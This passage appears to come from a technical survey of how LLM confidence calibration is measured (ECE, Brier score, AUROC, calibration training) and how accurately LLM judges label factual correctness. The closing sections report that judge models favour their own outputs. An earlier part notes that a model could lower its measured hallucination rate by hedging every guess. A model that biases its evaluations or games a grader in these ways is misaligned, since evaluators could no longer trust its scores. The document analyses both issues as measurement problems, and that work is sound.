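The same paper points out that calibration depends on both the model and the questions. If the second model is given a harder test, where it gets 40% right, and still reports 0.67 confidence every time, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.27 even though the model hasn't changed. A low ECE on trivia is therefore weak evidence of calibration on legal questions. A low ECE on a mixed test can also hide miscalibration within each subject. If a test has equal numbers of geography and law questions, a model that always reports 0.8 confidence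 and gets all the geography questions but only 60% of the law questions right has an ECE of 0, despite being underconfident on geography and overconfident on law.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 50 answers at 0.82 confidence, of which 48 are right, and 50 at 0.88, of which 37 are right. Both the average confidence and the accuracy are 0.85, so the gap is 0. If the evaluator splits the bin at 0.85, each half has a gap of 0.14.

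Narrower bins reveal more of these errors, but they contain fewer answers, so chance has more effect. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 0.8 will often get seven or nine right instead of eight, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. With 1,000 answers, the average gap is about 0.01. ECE ignores the direction of these gaps, so they don't cancel across bins, and a well-calibrated model can get a poor score on a small test.

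There is no standard choice of bins, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition of ECE leaves it open. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), bins with equal numbers give a less biased estimate. But they suit stated percentages less well, because models repeat a few round numbers and the evaluator would have to split identical values between bins arbitrarily. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes variants of ECE without bins. An evaluator who uses bins should report their type and number, along with the number of answers, and check whether the ranking of the models stays the same with different bins.

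### Brier score, AUROC and risk-coverage curves

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 1.0 gives 0.30.

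If all the answers in a group share one confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\big)^2 \;-\; \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{acc}_m - \text{acc}\big)^2 \;+\; \text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$$

where $\text{acc}$ without a subscript is the overall accuracy. The first part measures miscalibration. The second rewards a model for using different confidence levels for answers that really do differ in accuracy. The third depends only on how many answers are right. The model with two confidence levels scores 0.0250 − 0.0096 + 0.2211 = 0.2365. The model that always says 0.67 scores 0.2211, which is better, because the first model loses more through overconfidence than it gains by telling its answers apart.

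*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

A *risk-coverage curve* shows how much this separation reduces errors when the model can decline to answer. The evaluator ranks the answers by confidence, keeps only the most confident ones, and plots the error rate (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). If the model with two confidence levels answers only when its confidence is 0.95, it covers 60% of the questions and gets 25% of those wrong. At full coverage, it gets 33% wrong. Declining questions doesn't lower the error rate for the model whose confidence is always 0.67, because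 it can only choose them at random.

The last column below shows the first model after someone has corrected its two confidence levels to 0.75 and 0.55.

| | Says 0.95 or 0.60 | Always says 0.67 | Says 0.75 or 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2365 | 0.2211 | 0.2115 |
| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Error rate when answering 60% | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| Error rate when answering everything | 33% | 33% | 33% |

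ECE doesn't distinguish between the last two models, and AUROC doesn't distinguish between the first and the last. Someone choosing a model to route doubtful answers to a human should look first at AUROC or the risk-coverage curve, because recalibrating on questions with known answers can often fix miscalibration but can't make confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones if they don't already. Someone who will show the percentages to users also needs low miscalibration.

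In real results too, a confidence measure can do badly on one property and well on the other. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared seven sources of confidence on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average token probability of the answer had an ECE of 0.36, among the worst, but the highest AUROC, 0.72. The model had usually reached an answer during its reasoning, so all its token probabilities were high, but they were somewhat higher for right answers.

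AUROC has its own weaknesses. In Yoon and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, some models reported 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the closest one. The mismatch was a clue that something was wrong, which raised their AUROC. Open questions don't provide that clue.

### Base models and tuned models

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Companies then tune it to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that this tuning made GPT-4's token probabilities less well calibrated, and *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found the same effect in the open model Llama 2 70B. The second paper also found that, for several closed models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token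 probabilities.

Some of the lost calibration is easy to restore. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models became fairly well calibrated after *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. A number above 1 lowers the model's confidence in its top answer without changing which answer that is. Guo and colleagues had already recommended the method for image and document classifiers. It requires access to the raw scores and a set of questions with known answers.

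*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) calibrates a model's confidence using a small base model instead of known answers. This lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. Suppose that for each question in a group, a base model gives 70% probability to answers with one particular meaning, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from them would improve the model's predictions of text, which is what its training optimises, so training should remove the mismatch. This requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, which it often can't do if it reasons at length first.

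The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but gives no reason to expect it from tuned models or models that reason step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, measuring confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed. Only the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Parts of the theoretical argument remain unproved, but the experimental results fit it well.

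Tuning can also improve calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen3 and found that the tuned versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC across model sizes with all three methods it used. The effect seems to depend on the kind of tuning and on how the evaluator obtains the confidence, so a result for one model's token probabilities is weak evidence about another model's stated percentages.

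### Overconfidence in stated percentages

Early chat models reported high confidence almost regardless of the question. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that most of the percentages they gave were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, which may reflect how people write about confidence. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna had average ECEs above 0.377.

Later models are better calibrated but still overconfident on average. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct. The models were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists have long observed this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in people. It arises whenever confidence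 falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the correct probability. On the one-year questions, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the correct probability was 9.6%.

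Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' guesses scored only slightly higher, at 54.2% compared with 52.8%, but their average stated confidence was 53.5%, while the chat models' was 66.5%. The task suits reasoning models because a model can work out the probability from what it remembers about life expectancy, which it can't do for a date it has forgotten.

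### The calibration errors published with Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that its makers kept only if leading models of the time failed them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) asks each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, adopts the same measure and gives the formula:

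$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{k} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\big(\text{acc}(B_k)-\text{conf}(B_k)\big)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. On the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than ECE, and in the example with two confidence levels it is 0.16 instead of 0.14. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable.

When Humanity's Last Exam first appeared, the models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, has continued to publish results. The August 2025 figures below are from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*. The other figures are from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* as it stood in late November 2026.

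| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate in August 2025 | 25.3% | 50% |
| Most accurate in November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% |
| Second in November 2026 | 46.5% | 20% |
| Third in November 2026 | 46.4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |

Part of the improvement in calibration error since 2025 comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that gives 95% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of 90% if it gets 5% right, and of 40% if it gets 55% right. The leader's calibration error of 39% could come from a model that is almost always about 94% confident.

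The second model's average confidence, by contrast, was at most about 67%, because the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can't exceed its RMS error. The third model had the same accuracy and a calibration error of 51%, about the same as the leader's in August 2025, so higher accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee better calibration.

Wrong reference answers also inflate these figures, because a confident correct answer then counts as a confident error. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and retested several models. Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56% to 49% on the whole set. On the revised questions alone, its calibration error fell from 74% to 45% and its accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9%. The model was still very overconfident, but less than first measured.

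### Reasoning models and the frontier models of 2026

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built on the same base models. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the non-reasoning version, although their accuracies were within a percentage point of each other. The non-reasoning version's stated confidence was about 85% or 95% for more than four-fifths of its answers.

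Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to steps the models take while reasoning, such as considering another answer and then rejecting it. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on and got much worse when the researchers removed these steps.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers and became more overconfident as they reasoned longer. Asking them to examine their own reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The high confidence in wrong answers is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' results, because a reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be badly overconfident. However, the two studies do seem to disagree about the effect of longer reasoning.

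ffrench-Constant and colleagues' results suggest that more reasoning helps only up to a point. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. Their test has 200 private multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A random guesser who always says 25% would score 0.1875.

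| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| Random guesser who says 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done better by saying 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. The human score is a rough reference point because it comes from one person with internet access and a minute per question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, but its Brier score matches Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places. Brier scores also reward accuracy, so they can't show on their own which model is best calibrated.

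Calibration differed widely between companies' models in results from the autumn of 2026. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its stated confidences fell between 90% and 100%, so they were little help in finding the wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range and was close to calibrated on straightforward questions, but it was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Fable 5 had only about 120 scored answers in the buried condition, so small differences there mean little.

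*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on attributing texts to authors by age. For five models, stated confidence had no useful relationship to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so the percentage mostly reflected which model gave it. The task is unusual, and models that can't do it may have nothing to base a confidence on. Still, this result is a reason to measure AUROC on one's own questions before relying on a model's percentages.

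### Training models to state their confidence

The usual way to train a reasoning model gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing just as accuracy scores do. Damani and colleagues added the Brier score to this reward. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states a confidence of $q$, its reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A right answer with full confidence scores 1, a wrong answer with full confidence scores −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that highest value is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model maximizes its expected score by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

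Without the first term, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving answers it is sure are wrong and stating 0% confidence. The scoring rule matters too. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.19, so the model would do better to give a certainly wrong answer at 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

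| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

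The ordinary reward produced a model that reported near-100% confidence every time. Its ECE of 0.37 equals the share of questions it got wrong, and its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.50, no better than chance. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other questions it halved the ECE to 0.21, which is still high. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

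Most of the gain came from the reward, not the prompt. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the new model skipped that analysis, its ECE was 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

Two later papers build on this approach. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, most of a model's remaining errors came with low confidence, and confident errors fell more than tenfold. Such a model may hallucinate as often as before, but a program or a reader can catch more of its false answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses a problem at the start of training. A model that nearly always gives its confidence as 95% rarely outputs other values, so it has little chance to learn that they would get a higher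 reward. First teaching the model to use a wider range of confidence levels improved both calibration and separation across 16 benchmarks.

### Calibration claim by claim

A single confidence for a whole biography is hard to interpret when some of its statements are true and others false. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* splits each answer into claims, as FActScore does, and gives every claim its own confidence. The paper uses GPT-4o to label each claim true or false using Wikipedia and Google, then computes ECE over the claims.

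The study compares five ways to assign the confidence. Two of them have the model write further answers to the same prompt and check whether those answers support the claim. The other three ask the model about the claim directly. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on FActScore's biographies and on LongFact, the questions written for SAFE:

| Source of each claim's confidence | Biographies: ECE | Biographies: AUROC | LongFact: ECE | LongFact: AUROC |
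|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all further answers that support the claim | 0.100 | 0.831 | 0.085 | 0.773 |
| Model's rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.711 | 0.035 | 0.669 |
| P(True), claim alone | 0.326 | 0.745 | 0.143 | 0.698 |
| P(True), claim with its context | 0.355 | 0.745 | 0.119 | 0.744 |
| Supporting answers as a share of those that support or contradict the claim | 0.374 | 0.642 | 0.126 | 0.585 |

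The first and last methods use the same additional answers and differ only in how they treat those that never mention the claim. The first counts them against the claim, while the last ignores them. The first does far better, so a model's failure to repeat a detail seems to be a useful warning sign.

On LongFact, the 0-to-10 rating has the lowest ECE but a much lower AUROC than the first method. This may be because most LongFact claims are true, so a model can match its average accuracy by rating nearly everything highly. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would choose a method that is worse at finding false claims.

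ECE is lower for whole answers than for individual claims because averaging lets overconfidence in one claim offset underconfidence in another. With the first method, Llama 3 8B's ECE on biographies was 0.100 for individual claims, but 0.056 when the evaluator compared each biography's average confidence with its share of true claims.

Semantic entropy can also score individual claims, such as those in a biography. Farquhar and colleagues had a model turn each claim into questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they averaged the entropy across the questions to score the claim. The questions kept the new answers on the same topic as the claim, whereas a regenerated sentence might have been about the person's family instead of their career. On 150 claims about 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4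 whether each one was likely to be true. It takes several extra queries per claim, so a biography with 40 claims needs well over a hundred.

Calibration can also change within an answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses tasks in which the correctness of each part is known in advance, so no judge has to label the claims. With average token probability as the confidence measure, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. Binning-based corrections kept ECE much lower for most of the answer, though not at the beginning. An evaluator who checks only the opening claims of long answers could therefore greatly underestimate the calibration error.

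## How LLM judges label factual correctness and how often they are right

Every metric described so far needs labels for answers or claims, and in most published results an LLM judge assigns them. How often the judge errs depends heavily on what the evaluator gives it.

### Three set-ups

The easiest task for an LLM judge is comparing a response with a reference answer. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience work this way. The judge needs little knowledge of the subject because someone has already looked up the answer, but any error in the reference carries over into the judge's labels.

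Without a reference answer, the judge can check a claim against a text, either the document that the subject model was summarising or passages found by a search, as in FActScore and SAFE. The judge often chooses between three labels: the text supports the claim, contradicts it, or doesn't settle it. The last label requires care, because a claim can be true and still have no support in the text. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, gave this warning about medical statements to two people who did the same job as their judge. They also needed a rule for claims such as "the note does not mention diabetes", which count as supported if the note really doesn't mention it.

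The evaluator can also have the judge answer from memory, without any evidence. This takes few resources, but the judge tends to fail on the same obscure facts as the subject model, as ChatGPT did when it checked FActScore's biographies without Wikipedia passages.

### Inside a grading prompt

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, used GPT-4o to label answers in English and Arabic. Their prompt is short enough to go through in full:

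1. **Task.** The judge must decide whether an answer is factually correct relative to a reference answer.
2. **Rules.** A paraphrase of the reference is correct. A partly correct answer with a clear factual error is a hallucination. "I don't know", "I am not sure" and "it depends" never are. If the reference contradicts a popular belief, the judge should trust the reference.
3. **Output.** The judge writes one sentence of reasoning, then 1 for a hallucination or 0 for anything else.
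4. **Item.** The question, the reference answer and the response follow.

The reasoning comes before the label because a model writes text in order, so reasoning written afterwards couldn't influence the label. Alansari and colleagues also fixed the model's random settings so that a second run should give the same labels.

Haas and colleagues' prompt for SimpleQA Verified is much longer, at 1,124 words, and includes many worked examples. The table shows the results of applying both prompts, and the one Jackson and colleagues wrote for AA-Omniscience, to three awkward responses. The first is a real response to a SimpleQA question, the second is adapted from a worked example in Haas and colleagues' prompt, and the third is invented.

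| Response | Haas and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues | Alansari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rounded number: "180 stars per hour", where the reference is 200 | Wrong, if the reference allows the usual 1% either way | Correct or wrong, depending on how precise "200" is | No rule for numbers |
| A hedged wrong answer: "Obama's child may be named James, but please check" | Wrong | Wrong | Two rules conflict |
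| A correct answer with a false aside: "Michio Sugeno, who invented the perceptron" | Correct | Correct or partially correct | Hallucination |

One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, and the reference answer is 200. AA-Omniscience requires a response to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. Under that rule, a response of 180 is correct if only the 2 is significant, because 180 rounds to 200, but wrong if the zeros are significant too. SimpleQA's original prompt had the same rule, and its judge graded this response inconsistently from one run to the next. Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with a range of accepted answers for each question. Of the 201 numerical answers they sorted, 44% needed an exact match, 42% could be off by about 1% and 6% could be off by about 5%. The rest were not real quantities.

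Two of the rules for Alansari and colleagues' judge conflict on the hedged answer: a clear factual error is a hallucination, but expressing uncertainty never is. If the judge applies the second rule, a subject model could get a much lower hallucination rate by hedging all its guesses.

Haas and colleagues want to know whether the model can produce the answer, so their judge ignores everything else in the response unless it contradicts the reference. Their score therefore doesn't count the false aside, even though a user would still read it. Alansari and colleagues do count it, but their reference answer would contain only Sugeno's name, so the judge would have to rely on its own knowledge that Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron.

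To find such cases, Haas and colleagues had the judge grade each response ten times with its randomness turned up, then read the responses whose grades varied most. An evaluator can do this before collecting any human labels.

### How often judges agree with people

Judges generally do well when they have a reference answer. In *CrossHallu*, a bilingual expert labelled 180 responses without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two agreed on 91.1% of them (95% confidence interval 86.7% to 95.0%), for a kappa of 0.82. GPT-4o had labelled half of these responses as hallucinations and half as sound. Hallucinations were the majority in the study's full data, so agreement could be different there. Because the study had only one annotator, it is also unknown how often two people would have agreed.

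*ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) tested models on questions about medical images. Two annotators with medical backgrounds labelled a tenth of the 7,031 questions. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, agreed with them on 94.0% of the final answers, and they agreed with each other on 96.2%. The judge also labelled three stages of each model's reasoning: its description of the image, the medical knowledge it recalled and how it combined the two. To do this, the judge compared each stage with reference reasoning written by a related model, Qwen3.5-Plus. If the reference reasoning contains a mistake, the judge may penalise a model for avoiding it.

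Agreement was much lower in an October 2026 study by Jang and colleagues. Their judge, Gemma 4 31B, checked individual claims from models' medical reasoning against an exam explanation or a patient's records. It also looked for pairs of claims that couldn't both be true.

| What the judge labelled | Items | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alansari and colleagues: answers | 180 | 0.82 | |
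| Yang and colleagues: final answers | about 700 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Same study: image reading | about 700 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Same study: recalled knowledge | about 700 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Same study: combining the two | about 700 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Jang and colleagues: claims against an exam explanation | 150 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Same study: claims against patient records | 100 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Same study: contradictory pairs | 100 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

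In the last three rows, the judge agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other. This can happen when one annotator is strict, the other is lenient and the judge falls in between, so it doesn't show that the judge is right more often than a person. The two annotators, both co-authors of the study, gave the same label to only 64% of the claims in each of the first two tasks, which left no firm standard to measure the judge against. When the exam explanation didn't settle a claim, the judge searched 346,691 medical passages for evidence, but Jang and colleagues compared the human labels only with the judge's labels from before that search.

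A judge can agree with people on most answers and still make errors mostly in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a judge with official reference answers to grade GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74. It wrongly failed 10.8% of them, often because an answer was right but less specific than the official one, and wrongly passed 0.9%. People marked 28.0% of the answers wrong and the judge marked 37.9% wrong, so the measured error rate was about ten points too high.

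By contrast, the LLM judge in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) rated correctness higher than people did. GPT-5.4 scored a chatbot's answers to students' policy questions from 0 to 2, using the passages that the chatbot had retrieved. Its average for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from people, and agreement between them was low, with a kappa of just 0.14. For whether the answers stuck to the passages, the averages were almost the same, at 1.67 and 1.63, but kappa was still only 0.40. As with FActScore, a judge's average can be close to people's even when many of its individual labels are wrong.

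LLM judges do best on short factual answers. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the judge agreed with one annotator on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question. Jackson and colleagues compared four candidate judges for AA-Omniscience and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview because it matched manual grading better than GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a large Qwen3 model. This suggests that the strongest model isn't always the best judge. Jackson's team didn't publish the agreement figures, so readers can't tell how many of the benchmark's labels are wrong.

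### When agreement falls

These studies suggest that LLM judges agree with people less when the judges have no reference answer, but the studies differ in their subjects, labels and judges. Jang and colleagues' annotators also disagreed with each other, so the lack of a reference answer can't be the only reason for their low figures. The FActScore experiment is cleaner evidence because it kept the facts and the judge the same and changed only the passages. But it dates from 2023, and current models have memorised much more.

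The evidence on long documents is less clear. In *DocScope* (2026), a test of reasoning over long documents, judges' labels for factual consistency had kappas between 0.77 and 0.88 against a human standard. Qwen3.6-Plus did best, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A judge can do well on long documents, but these figures don't show whether it would do better on short ones. In the HHEM results, accuracy was lower on longer interviews but higher on longer meetings. Evaluators working with long documents should measure a judge's agreement with human labels on those documents.

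Answers in specialist subjects seem to be easier to label when an expert has already written down the correct answer. In *Beyond Case Law*, two authors labelled the legal answers while looking at the official answers and the relevant documents. They agreed with a kappa of 0.88, and they argue that the labelling didn't require legal expertise. An LLM judge can be given the same help. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge's labels for scientific validity had a kappa of 0.82 with the combined labels of five experts. The kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91.

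Legal interpretation is harder to grade than a date or a name because it leaves more room for judgement. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and an LLM's grades differed substantially from those of the expert examiners. This result is weak evidence of how well LLMs grade short factual answers.

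*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies, but two of its examples show how much such figures can vary. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when it validated medical concepts, but only 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. In another study, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A published agreement rate therefore means little without the rule for combining the human labels.

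### Showing the judge labelled examples: FaithJudge

A judge can also use human labels as examples. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which checks a summary of an article after seeing other summaries of the same article that people have labelled. They tested it on FaithBench, which has labelled summaries by ten models for each article. The judge sees nine of the ten, along with their labels, the passages that people marked and the related parts of the article, and then decides whether the tenth contains a hallucination.

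The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy on FaithBench. The middle column is the best result from three prompts without examples.

| Judge | Without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Five of the six judges improved by 9 to 15 points, while Llama 3.1 8B did not improve. The examples probably help by showing how strict the annotators were and which parts of an article models tend to get wrong. If several models made the same mistake, the judge only has to match it to an example.

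With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with a clear, unwanted hallucination (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 sound ones (87%). The average of these two rates, 84.0%, excludes borderline summaries. FaithJudge also flagged 38 of the 67 questionable summaries and 34 of the 84 whose worst fault was a benign addition, so its labels are not much use for borderline cases. Giving it more examples considerably raised the share of hallucinated summaries it caught and slightly lowered the share of sound ones it passed.

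FaithJudge also improved the ranking of the ten models. With every kind of hallucination counted, it put six of the 45 possible pairs of models in the opposite order from the human labels, while Vectara's HHEM leaderboard reversed 16. (The closer match between HHEM and people described earlier used an older edition of FaithBench and left out benign additions.)

The method works only for articles that people have already annotated. That suits a leaderboard, which tests each new model on the same articles, but not a company checking summaries of new documents. The FaithBench examples also come from models released by 2024. If newer models make different kinds of mistakes, the examples may help less than they did in this test.

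### Panels of judges

Some evaluators use several judges instead of one. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark that tests whether models' answers are supported by a long document, combines the verdicts of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three judges were also being tested, and *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) reports that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. Averaging three judges would shrink that advantage to about 1.1%, but the test still wouldn't be neutral, because models from other companies have no judge from their own developer on the panel.

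A panel of judges might also be more accurate than its members. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time and costs three times as much as a single judge.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Tamber and colleagues combined Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o as FaithJudge judges. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel's expected balanced accuracy would be roughly 86%, based on their individual scores. The panel reached 80.7%, only 1.2 points more than GPT-4o alone. Adding o3-mini lowered the panel's score to 80.2%, well below the 84.0% that o3-mini reached by itself. On some of the other tasks they tried, a panel did beat its best member.

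*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found a similar result for safety labels. A majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single judge and 0.56 for the weakest. A panel therefore gives some protection to an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best.

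Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined all 2,497 panels of two to six judges from a pool of 12. Judge quality predicted self-preference much better than the number of model families on the panel did. Judges from different families often wrongly passed the same responses, which partly explains why some self-preference survived a majority vote. These tests covered programming and instruction following, but judges could easily also pass the same false claim if they had all learned the same popular misconception.

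### Biases that can change a factual label

The size of a judge's self-preference depends on the task and on how researchers measure it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked eight models' answers to medical questions, and every judge favoured its own, placing it on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Five of the models had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, so this bias could move a model from the bottom of that group almost to the top. The largest difference between models was still visible, since Claude Opus 5 came first in 69.3% of the judgments.

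*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own responses, nine were biased against them and three showed almost no bias. DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the strongest biases towards its own responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) therefore subtracts the preference that people show for the same answers, and then the excess preference of six unrelated judges. The remaining self-preference was positive for most pairs of judge and related model.

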